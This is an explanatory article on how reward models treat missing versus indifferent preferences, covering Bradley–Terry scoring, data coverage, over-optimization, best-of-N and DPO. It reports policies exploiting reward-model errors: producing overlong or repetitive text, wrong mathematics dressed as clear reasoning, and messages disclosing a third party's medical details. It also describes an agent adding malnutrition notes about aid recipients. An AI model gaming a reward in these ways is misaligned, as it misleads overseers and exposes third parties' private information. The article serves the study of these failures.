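# Missing preference data and genuine indifference in reward models

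## How reward models learn from comparisons, and what the comparisons leave out

A reward model is a learned function that assigns a number to an outcome, such as a chatbot's answer, meant to reflect how much people would like it. Developers train it on human judgments, most often choices between two answers to the same prompt. They then use it to train or steer another system, called the policy, toward outcomes that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People can judge only a small share of the outcomes a policy could produce, but the reward model assigns a score to any of them. A middling score may therefore mean that people judged an outcome and were indifferent to it, or that nobody was asked about it.

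Suppose a company is building an assistant that drafts workplace messages, and it pays raters to compare drafts on accuracy and tone. Some drafts get a date wrong and others are curt, so the raters' choices cover both faults well. By chance, no pair differs in whether the draft discloses a third party's private details. After training, the reward model scores two new drafts. One announces that a meeting has moved to Thursday. The other adds that it moved because a colleague, Dana, has chemotherapy on Wednesday. Both are accurate and polite, and they get the same score. An engineer who sees the tie might conclude that people do not mind the disclosure, although no rater expressed a view on it.

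### From a rater's choice to a score

A rater sees a prompt and two answers and marks one as better. The mark is relative. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that the chosen answer often beats only the alternative on the screen, and that both may be wrong. To turn many such marks into scores, most developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

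P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice, averaged over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.13 when the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower.

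The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every answer's score changes no prediction. The data therefore determine the scores only up to a constant (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*), and a score of zero has no meaning of its own.

The tie between the two drafts about Dana follows from the same arithmetic. Take the simplest reward model, a weighted sum:

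r = a × accuracy + t × tone + d × disclosure

The two drafts in each training pair have the same value for disclosure, so d is multiplied by zero and drops out of the loss, and the raters' choices cannot affect it. It ends at zero if it starts there, or if the developers follow the common practice of shrinking weights that the data do not support. It would also have ended near zero if raters had compared discreet drafts with disclosing ones and had no preference. A large neural network has no single weight like d, and it may score drafts differently based on a feature that raters never judged, but the comparisons still contain no direct evidence about that feature.

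### How the score steers the policy

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left unchecked, this can go badly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists policies that produced repeated text, switched languages, or gave easy-to-follow mathematical reasoning with wildly incorrect answers. Most developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this step. The policy then maximizes

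average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference policy)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and λ sets the price of moving.

Best-of-N selection uses the same scores without further training. The policy generates N answers, say sixteen, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

A tie in reward does not by itself change the policy. But suppose raters found messages that gave a reason for the change more complete, and the reward model therefore scores such drafts slightly higher for accuracy. Best-of-16 will then tend to return the draft about Dana's chemotherapy whenever it is among the sixteen, and reinforcement learning will make such drafts more common. The reference-policy penalty slows this down but cannot supply the missing preference, because it only keeps the policy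 close to the reference policy, which may already disclose such details.

An experiment in *PrivMeSA* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the problem. In its medical system, a local model consults a remote one and can send it details about a patient. The local model sent a personal detail in 51% of episodes at the start of training. Late in training, that share was 40.1% when the reward covered only accuracy and 6.6% when it also included privacy terms. The developers wrote those terms themselves instead of learning them from raters, so the result is evidence about what an optimizer does when the reward has a gap, not about how the gap arises.

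### What the comparisons leave out

Pukdee and colleagues prove that when people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, training with enough data recovers the right preference probabilities for the pairs that the data compare, but the guarantee does not extend to other pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the reward "underdetermined" beyond the coverage of the data, meaning that many different reward functions fit the same choices. Coverage here is how well the judged outcomes represent those the policy can produce.

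Pukdee and colleagues also measure coverage, using a quantity called connectivity. When connectivity is low, two candidate reward functions can agree on nearly all the training comparisons and still differ on the answers that matter at test time. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on general requests from one of the four, UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasize safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test set (3.3 and 0.85, in units of 10⁻⁴) and gave accuracies of 74.0% and 74.8%. A third, SHP, had a connectivity of 15.1 and reached 78.4%. Connectivity doesn't fully explain accuracy, because UltraFeedback's own training pairs had a connectivity of only 9.0 but gave the highest accuracy, 82.2%, which Pukdee and colleagues attribute to larger gaps between scores. The answer key also came from another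 reward model, not people, but the results still suggest that a large, carefully built dataset can cover the wrong comparisons.

An audit in *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough picture of which subjects get little coverage. It sorted 6,501 texts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data by the main human value in each. Information seeking accounted for 37% and wisdom or knowledge for 31%, while justice and human or animal rights together made up 3%. Each text got only one label, so rights may well come up in texts labeled with other values. But a reward model learns little about rights from a conversation about them unless the two answers treat them differently, which the audit did not check.

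### Four states behind an even or absent preference

An even score, or an even split of votes, can arise from four quite different states of affairs.

Engineers are most likely to assume indifference, which means that a person has considered two outcomes and values them equally. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, tests for it with requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", to which "red" and "green" are equally good answers. Further labels from the same people would continue to split evenly between the two answers, or would be ties if the form allowed them. Lambert notes that a scale with an even number of points does not.

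A person in conflict has considered two outcomes and cannot rank them because important reasons favor each. For example, a rater might compare two replies to a patient who asks about a grim prognosis, one frank and one gentle but vague, and be unwilling to put either honesty or kindness first. *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures* (Hamadi and Kaci, 2019), a study of French university admissions, formally defines two options as indifferent when each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable when neither is. A single score cannot express incomparability, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. A forced choice between the replies may look random, just as it would if the rater were indifferent. Correcting a typo in the frank reply and asking again can separate the two cases. A rater who valued the replies equally should now choose the corrected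 one, while a rater torn between honesty and kindness will probably still be torn.

Raters can split evenly even when every one of them has a firm view. Half may enjoy a reply that teases the user, and half may find it rude. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and that two reasonable annotators may differ. If developers record who cast each vote and ask the same people about similar pairs, they will find that the raters disagree with one another. Collecting more votes will measure the split more precisely but won't remove it.

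The preference in the case of Dana's chemotherapy is missing because no judgment exists, whatever people would have said. New labels could reveal any of the other states, or a strong preference. For privacy, there is evidence about which they would reveal. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people pairs of messages and posts that AI agents had written in invented scenarios. In one scenario, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to send an aid agency the names, family sizes and registration numbers of households due for extra rations, and it added clinical notes on malnutrition. The annotators marked which responses leaked sensitive information and which they preferred. On average, two annotators agreed on whether a response leaked information 78% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.56, where 1 is perfect. So people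 mostly shared a view, with some real disagreement. Agreement may be lower on ordinary messages, because the researchers kept only pairs in which AI judges had found a leak and mostly agreed on the better response.

The labels also contained information that the models lacked. Before training on them, three small language models predicted the annotators' preference in 43% to 52% of held-out pairs, which Tamber and colleagues describe as near chance. After training, the models predicted it in 77% to 83% of pairs.

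A recorded choice also may not reflect a judgment on the feature that matters. If the line about Dana sits deep in a long message, a hurried rater may compare two drafts without noticing that they differ on disclosure. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in value by an attention factor before it enters the Bradley–Terry formula. With a true gap of 4 and an attention factor of 1 (full attention), the rater has a 98% chance of choosing the better draft. With a factor of 0.01, the chance is 51%, barely distinguishable from indifference. Developers can estimate only the product of the gap and the attention factor from more votes of the same kind. Even if they knew the attention factor, Xing's lower bound implies that they would need at least about 2,000 votes to learn which draft is better with a 5% risk of error. Asking the rater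 directly about disclosure would take much less effort.

Response times might help too. In a perceptual experiment that Xing reanalyzed, 25 people compared the tilt of two bars, and their average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the options were tied to 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. It is unclear whether response times would follow such a regular pattern for people reading chatbot answers.

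### Neutral, suspect or unknown

Developers who know that some outcomes are unlabeled can treat them in three broad ways. Suppose the discreet draft about the meeting scores 1.2, and the draft that mentions chemotherapy scores 1.3 because it explains more.

They can treat the disclosure as neutral, so that it adds zero and the draft containing it wins. The crudest version of this policy is a default-zero reward, which gives every unlabeled outcome a reward of zero.

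Developers can mark down an answer whose score is uncertain. A standard reward model gives each answer one number, and *RewardUQ* (2026) describes alternatives that add upper and lower bounds to reflect epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and would shrink with more labels. If the lower bound is 0.9 for the disclosing draft and close to 1.2 for the discreet one, a developer who ranks answers by their lower bounds, an approach called pessimism, will pick the discreet draft.

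Developers can also treat the missing preference as unknown. An abstaining reward model returns "no score" for the disclosing draft and leaves the decision to another rule or judge, perhaps a person who can be asked about medical details. What the policy learns then depends on that rule. If the rule discards unscored drafts, the policy gets no credit for disclosure. If it scores them zero, the result is the same as treating the missing preference as neutral.

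An abstaining reward model, which withholds its score, is easy to confuse with a chatbot that answers "I don't know". *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) concerns the chatbot. When the documents supplied with a legal question do not contain the answer, the paper's training pairs rank a response that abstains above one that attempts an answer. A reward model trained on those pairs should give "I don't know" a high score, so the reward model itself does not abstain. An abstaining reward model may withhold its score even from a complete and confident answer, such as a well-written message explaining exactly why the meeting moved.

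## How a reward model scores outcomes that nobody compared

A weight of zero can mean that people are indifferent or that data on their preference is missing. The true weight could plausibly be further from zero when the data is missing, and a small worked example shows how much further.

### Two weights of zero

Suppose the company with the message-drafting assistant uses a reward model that is a weighted sum of features. Feature B counts the contractions in a draft, such as "it's", and feature C counts the private details it discloses about third parties. Before seeing any data, the developers choose a prior for each weight, a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0,1). The prior keeps weights near zero unless the data support other values. Raters then compare 100 pairs of drafts. The two drafts in each pair have the same value of C, but one has one more contraction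 than the other. Raters choose the draft with more contractions in 50 of the pairs.

Both weights have a best estimate of 0, B's because raters split evenly and C's because no choice moved the estimate from its prior value. The uncertainty in each weight depends on its total precision, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The prior contributes a precision of 1, and each comparison in which the feature differs by one unit adds p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first draft. When p is 0.5, each comparison adds 0.25, so B's precision is 1 + 100 × 0.25 = 26 and its standard deviation is 1/√26, or about 0.20. C's precision and standard deviation both remain 1. Putting weights two standard deviations either side of zero into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a plausible range for raters' preferences.

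| | Feature B (contractions) | Feature C (private details) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the feature differed | 100 | 0 |
| Estimated weight | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the weight | 0.20 | 1 |
| Plausible chance that a rater prefers one unit more | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.12 to 0.88 |

Raters are therefore nearly indifferent to an extra contraction, or nearly evenly divided over it. An extra private detail might put off seven in eight raters, or it might please seven in eight.

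The range for C comes entirely from the prior. If the developers had assumed a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the range for C would run from 0.002 to 0.998, while the range for B would barely change, because 100 comparisons outweigh either prior. The uncertainty about C also grows with the number of private details in a draft. A draft with five private details has the same estimated reward as a draft with none, but the standard deviation of the difference is 5, compared with about 1 for five extra contractions. Training could therefore add many private details to the policy's drafts without changing their score.

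A few labels would help a lot. If raters compared ten pairs that differed by one private detail and chose the discreet draft nine times, the estimated weight on C would fall to −1.24. The plausible range for the probability that a rater prefers disclosure would then be 0.08 to 0.49.

A point estimate cannot distinguish B from C because it is the same for both. A single score does not include the variance, but developers can estimate it, for instance by training several reward models and checking where they disagree.

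Connectivity, the measure of coverage from the previous section, leads to the same diagnosis without a prior. Pukdee and colleagues show that, for a weighted sum, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix, which is roughly how much the training comparisons vary in the direction where they vary least. Here the comparisons don't vary in C at all, so connectivity is zero. Their bound on the reward model's error divides by connectivity, so it gives no guarantee for drafts that differ in C.

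### Scores without a zero point

The zero in this example is meaningful only because the developers chose a prior centered on it. Comparisons pair answers to the same prompt, so the data do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding any function of the prompt to the reward leaves the likelihood of the data unchanged. Suppose two announcements of a moved meeting score 1.2 and 1.3, and two drafts of a condolence note score −2 and −3. If 10 were added to both condolence scores, the model would predict the same choices within each pair. An engineer therefore cannot conclude from these scores that the condolence notes are worse than the announcements.

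Researchers who want comparable scores have to choose a zero point themselves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shifts each reward model's scores so that the initial policy's average is 0. On that scale, a score of 0 means that an answer is about as good as what the policy wrote before training, not that people are indifferent to it. Raters can supply a more useful zero if they also compare answers with an outside option, such as sending no message.

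The lack of a fixed zero does little harm when all the candidate answers to a prompt are scored on one scale. Adding the same constant to every score does not change which answer best-of-N selection returns. The constant also cancels in the best policy under the KL penalty, which weights each answer by its reference probability times exp(r/λ). The missing zero causes problems when some answers to a prompt are scored on a different scale from the others.

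### Answers that raters never compared with each other

Preference data can fail to determine how two answers rank even when raters have judged both. Suppose raters compare two discreet drafts about the moved meeting with each other, and two drafts that mention Dana's chemotherapy with each other. In each pair, they tend to prefer the first draft. Scores of 1 and 0 for both pairs fit these choices. If the discreet pair keeps those scores, −4 and −5 for the disclosing pair also fit, as do 6 and 5. The data therefore don't determine whether disclosure is better or worse than discretion. Only comparisons between discreet and disclosing drafts could settle that.

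In a graph where each answer is a point and each comparison is a line, these four drafts form two separate pieces. Pukdee and colleagues show that when a reward model has a separate score for every item, connectivity is equivalent to the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well connected a graph is. The Fiedler value is zero when the graph is in separate pieces and small when only a few lines join them.

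Real datasets seldom split into groups with no comparisons between them, but a common way of building them leaves very few comparisons between some answers. Developers draw N answers from a model, ask a judge to pick the best, and pair it with either the worst of the rest or a random one. With N = 2 this is an ordinary comparison. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that raising N has two opposite effects, the first of which is to widen the gaps between scores. When the rejected answer is an independent random draw, a case they solve exactly, the gap between an answer at the 90th percentile of quality and one at the 60th grows by log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, with each extra candidate.

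Raising N also lowers connectivity, because the same few answers keep winning. As N grows, the graph approaches a star with the best answer at its center. If the rejected answer is instead the worst of a separate set of N, the graph approaches a single line between the best answer and the worst. In either case, the judge hardly ever compares two middling answers, so there is little direct evidence for their relative scores.

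The experiments only partly support this. On synthetic data, large values of N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upward, N = 2 did as well or better, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percent. Pukdee and colleagues then generated answers to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another reward model to judge them. On these answers, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and with more data small N matched large N but never beat it. The researchers suggest that connectivity may matter less here because the test pairs do not cover all possible answers evenly.

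Accuracy also depended on which answers went into the pool. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, including more low-scoring answers raised accuracy, while including more high-scoring answers lowered it substantially. According to Pukdee and colleagues' theory, answers that are flawed but not dangerous widen the gap that the reward model learns between harmful and acceptable ones. A pool of mainly good answers would then prepare a reward model poorly for the comparisons that matter for safety.

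### Why neural reward models do not fall back on the prior

In the weighted sum, the weight on C stayed at zero because no comparison involved it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyze a model in which the same thing happens to whole answers. Each answer's true reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution. A comparison provides information only about the answers in it, so the best estimate of an uncompared answer's reward is the prior mean.

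A neural network scores all answers with the same parameters, so an update that raises the score of a chosen answer also changes the scores of answers that resemble it. Developers use networks for this reason, since nobody could label every answer. But an unlabeled answer then gets its score from whichever learned features it triggers, and nothing in the training loss pulls that score back toward an average.

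In the weighted sum, a feature can get credit that no rater gave it. Suppose that, in a different dataset, every draft that gives a reason also discloses a private detail. Raters like these drafts, and there are enough comparisons to fix the combined weight of the two features at 0.8. With an N(0,1) prior on each weight, the best estimate splits the credit evenly, giving each feature a weight of 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. A draft that discloses a diagnosis but gives no reason then scores 0.4 more than a draft that has neither feature.

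Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested a neural version of this problem on UltraFeedback, which rates answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction following, and built training sets in which the correlation between the two ratings ranged from 0 to 0.9. The reward models received only the text and the resulting choices. At a correlation of 0.6, accuracy was 67.8% on new examples with the same correlation and 59.7% on examples with a negative correlation. At 0.9, the figures were 67.6% and 57.8%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the 0.6 case is close to what a developer would meet in practice.

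Accuracy on familiar examples was similar across the training sets, at 69.3% with no correlation and 67.6% with the highest correlation. A developer who tests a reward model on held-out pairs from the same source would therefore see little sign of the problem. Even with no correlation in training, accuracy fell to 64.5% on the shifted examples, so correlation between the two ratings accounts for only part of the loss.

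In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar removed some kinds of judgment altogether. They used a version of HH-RLHF with synthetic labels that score each pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and they told the reward model which of the two to apply. In the extreme case, the training data scored ordinary requests only for helpfulness and provocative requests only for harmlessness. All three kinds of reward model they trained did well on new examples of those two combinations, but accuracy on the missing combinations, such as the helpfulness of replies to provocative requests, was just under 55%, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy improved when the training data included some examples of the missing combinations. Discouraging the model from using the type of request as a cue during training helped further but could not replace the missing labels.

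A reward model can also extrapolate wrongly along a feature that raters did judge. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, even past the point where people would tire of reading. The researchers report seeing optimized policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

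### Selecting the highest score also selects overestimates

An extrapolated score may be too high or too low. Even if the two errors were equally common, they would not cancel on average as they would if the policy chose answers at random, because an optimizer favors answers with high scores, including those scored too high.

Suppose sixteen drafts are equally good. Eight resemble the training data, and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2. The other eight come from an unlabeled region, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The errors average zero in both groups. If they are also independent and normal, best-of-16 selection picks a draft from the unlabeled region about 98% of the time, and that draft's score is about 1.4 too high on average. Selection favors the unfamiliar drafts only because the reward model makes its largest errors on them.

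A model that returned to the prior mean would not behave this way, because it would give all eight unfamiliar drafts the same average score. Aouad and colleagues prove that when the score is the exact average of the true reward given the data, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected score. A lack of labels therefore pulls the policy toward unlabeled outcomes only if the model also extrapolates.

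Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, describe the simplest version of the problem. One of two answers scores slightly higher, but its score is much less certain. Standard RLHF selects that answer, while they consider the other more reasonable. The drafts about Dana are an example, with the disclosing draft at 1.3 and the discreet one at 1.2. But preferring the lower-scoring answer requires a further premise. If 1.3 were a sound estimate of the average reward, a company that cared only about the average should send the disclosing draft. The argument for the discreet draft is that 1.3 is an extrapolation, or that disclosing a diagnosis could do more harm than a fuller explanation could do good.

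Gao and colleagues derive how much of a high score to believe. Let the learned reward be the true reward X plus independent normal noise Z, both with mean zero. An answer with a learned reward of s then has an expected true reward of

s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If Var(X) = 1, an answer with a score of 2 has an expected true reward of 1.92 when the noise variance is 0.04, and of 1 when the noise variance is 1. With this kind of noise, the true reward falls short of a high score on average, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Such noise therefore cannot explain over-optimization, the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Over-optimization requires errors that get worse as optimization proceeds.

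### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the purpose, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 comparisons, which served to train and test smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model. Gold scores first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, they followed

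gold reward = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with log d in place of the second d.

More training data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given distance from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They infer from the shape of the curves that most of the fall in gold reward came from answers unlike those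 in the proxy's training data, but they did not measure how unfamiliar the answers were.

Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. They prove that a policy with a KL budget of K, trained on M comparisons, can improve on the average answer by at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The second part of the bound comes from the treatment of uncompared answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. Every other answer has an expected reward equal to the average, so choosing it gains nothing. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. If M is 10,000 and p is 1%,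 the logarithm is 5.3, and a KL budget above 5.3, roughly that of best-of-550, does not raise the limit.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They raised the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for each proxy, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. As M grew 500-fold, √(log M) rose only from 2.5 to 3.6. The theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards or which prompts will come up. Labels aimed at a known gap, such as the ten comparisons on disclosure, might do much better.

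### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model can be accurate on average and still badly wrong about the answers that an optimizer finds. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain answer once in 400 tries, and the reward model overrates it by 2 points. That answer adds 2²/400 = 0.01 to the mean squared error. A developer would probably be pleased with a mean squared error of 0.01, but the 400 candidates in best-of-400 sampling would include the overrated answer more often than not.

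Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a limit on every method of selecting answers. They measure the reward model's error on answers from the reference policy, which amounts to assuming that the labels cover what that policy usually writes. For a better policy, they define a coverage coefficient: the ratio of its probability for an answer to the reference policy's probability, averaged over the better policy's own answers. A policy that always gave the 1-in-400 answer would have a coefficient of 400, and a higher coefficient means poorer coverage. For any selection method, they prove, there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

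¼ √(coverage coefficient × mean squared error)

With a coefficient of 400 and an error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.5. With a coefficient of 16, it is 0.1.

Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the shortfall for best-of-N has two parts. One shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The other grows as √(N × mean squared error), because a larger sample is also more likely to include rare answers on which the reward model may be wrong. They prove that the second part is unavoidable in some cases, so the shortfall in those cases keeps growing with N. These are worst cases, and a particular reward model may be more reliable on rare answers. Still, when they used a reward model called OASST to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. Their proposed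 algorithm instead limits how far the policy can move toward rare answers.

### Direct preference optimization and answers outside the data

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalized objective, in which each answer's reward equals

λ × log(policy's probability / reference policy's probability)

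plus a constant for the prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until it predicts the raters' choices.

The resulting loss depends only on how the ratio of the two answers' probabilities changes. The loss is the same if the chosen answer's probability doubles while the rejected answer's does not change, or if the chosen answer's halves while the rejected answer's falls to a quarter of its original value. In the second case, the policy must move the lost probability to other answers, and the comparison does not determine which.

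*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. Raters compare the first two and split evenly, and nobody judges the third. The policy minimizes the DPO loss if it gives each of the first two answers a probability of one half. It also minimizes the loss if it gives both a probability of zero and always produces the third, even though the raters' indifference between the first two is no evidence about the third.

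The researchers then trained a small network to choose paths through a tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO and two related methods all moved substantial probability to paths outside the data, while the probability of the two compared paths fell. In language models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts, the same three methods over-optimized much as ordinary RLHF does. When the researchers allowed large departures from the reference policy, quality, as judged by GPT-4, peaked after about a quarter of the training data and then declined. The reward implied by the policy also tracked answer length more closely in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger ones, which suggests that weaker models extrapolate more from simple features.

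*Rethinking DPO* (2025) looked more directly at where the probability goes by tracking the combined probability of the chosen and rejected answers, which declined gradually during training. Since probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of all other answers must have risen. Some of the answers that gained could be harmless paraphrases of the chosen answer, although *Rethinking DPO* argues that similar answers probably lose probability too.

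*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probability of an answer left out of the preference data. The experiment sampled 500 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, then trained the model with five correct answers as preferred and five incorrect ones as rejected, deliberately omitting the model's most likely answer. During training, the omitted answer gained probability along with the preferred ones. The paper's explanation is that the answer was already likely, so in this case the model's existing tendencies determined the result where the data had no comparison. The experiment used one small model and ten training answers, and it is unclear how often this happens in full-scale training.

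Unstable training could produce similar shifts, so *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), which calls the effect "likelihood displacement", discarded every run in which the loss rose at any step. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes routinely measuring how much training has changed the probability of preferred answers and, separately, that of unrelated or corrupted text.

Developers usually train the reference policy on the preferred answers first, so almost any later change makes those answers less likely. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality improved at first as the probability of these answers fell, and declined only when it fell further. A developer who tracks only this probability cannot tell whether the policy has moved to better answers or merely to ones nobody has judged.

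Theoretical results for DPO show the same weakness. Barla and colleagues explain that the known guarantees for methods that don't account for uncertainty require data covering every policy the training could produce. Without such data, DPO may produce a policy much worse than one that the comparisons cover well. Methods that penalize uncertainty need good coverage only of the policy they are trying to match.

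## Labels for ties, conflict and "can't tell"

A rater who cannot say which of two drafts is better may have to pick one anyway, or the form may offer a button such as "equal" or "skip". The training code then stores the answer as a full vote for one draft, as half a vote for each, or not at all, so the same inability to choose can affect the reward model in quite different ways.

### From the rater's click to the training data

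Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of short clips of simulated robots or Atari games and had them choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Contractors were to choose "tie" if the clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. According to the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task, there would be many ties when the pendulum had fallen and many "can't tells" when it was off the screen.

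The database stored a preference as a full vote for one clip and a tie as half a vote for each. It left out "can't tell" answers. With half a vote each way, the loss is

−½ log p − ½ log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance that the rater prefers the first clip. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and it rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. A tie thus pulls the two scores together, while a "can't tell" has no effect on them.

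Some Atari clips began after the player had died and contained nothing to judge. Under the instructions, raters could treat such a clip as "purely average play". In these cases a middling score came from that rule, before any model was trained on the data.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat model, says that raters had to choose one of two answers and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better/unsure". The form had no separate "tie" or "can't tell" option, so the lowest rating covers raters who find the answers equal, are torn between them or do not understand them. In every case the data contain a chosen and a rejected answer, and training pushes their scores apart.

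Meta used the ratings in the loss by requiring a larger gap, or margin, between the two scores when the preference was stronger. At the lowest level the margin was zero, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. That loss still rewards a gap in the direction of the rater's choice. The reward models predicted choices at this level only slightly better than chance, which is 50%. On held-out safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the rater 94.3% of the time when the choice was "significantly better" and 55.3% of the time at the lowest level. For the helpfulness model on helpfulness comparisons, the figures were 80.7% and 54.7%.

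Meta's raters also recorded whether each answer was safe. In 35% of the safety comparisons both answers were unsafe, and the rater still had to choose one. Meta excluded comparisons in which the rater chose an unsafe answer over a safe one, on the grounds that people would prefer the safer answer. The reward model was therefore not trained on any comparisons in which a rater chose an unsafe answer over a safe one because it was more useful.

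*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates raters who can answer "equal" or skip a pair. One simulated rater answers "equal" when the true rewards of two clips differ by less than a threshold. Another skips a pair when both clips score below a threshold, so it would skip many of the pairs of unsafe answers that Meta's raters had to rank. The code stores "equal" as half a vote for each clip and discards skipped pairs.

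| Source of the labels | Rater sees no difference | Rater cannot or will not judge |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Half a vote for each clip | Nothing stored |
| Lee and colleagues (simulated) | Half a vote for each clip | Nothing stored, if both clips are poor |
| *Llama 2* | Full vote for one answer, with no margin | Full vote for one answer, with no margin |

Lee and colleagues used simulated raters to train two algorithms on four simulated robot tasks. On hard tasks such as making a four-legged robot walk, the raters who could answer "equal" or skip produced better policies than a perfect rater who always named the better clip. One possible reason is that labeling a barely better clip as the clear winner overstates the difference. Raters who got 10% of their labels wrong often produced much worse policies, which is a reason not to make people guess. But the simulated raters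 always know the true reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who are confused or torn.

### How dropping ties turns indifference into missing data

Ties can be common when the form allows them. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), raters marked 39 of 96 pairs of answers as equally good. In the other 57 pairs, their choice matched an AI judge's ranking 41 times, or 72%. If the form had forced a choice and the raters had guessed on the 39 ties, the expected match rate across all 96 pairs would have been 63%.

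Many developers nevertheless train on data with no ties. Lambert reports that the most common practice is to reduce graded ratings to a chosen and a rejected answer, which leaves no way to record a tie. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta filtered out pairs with similar responses before training Llama 3's reward model, and removed the margin because it helped less as the data grew.

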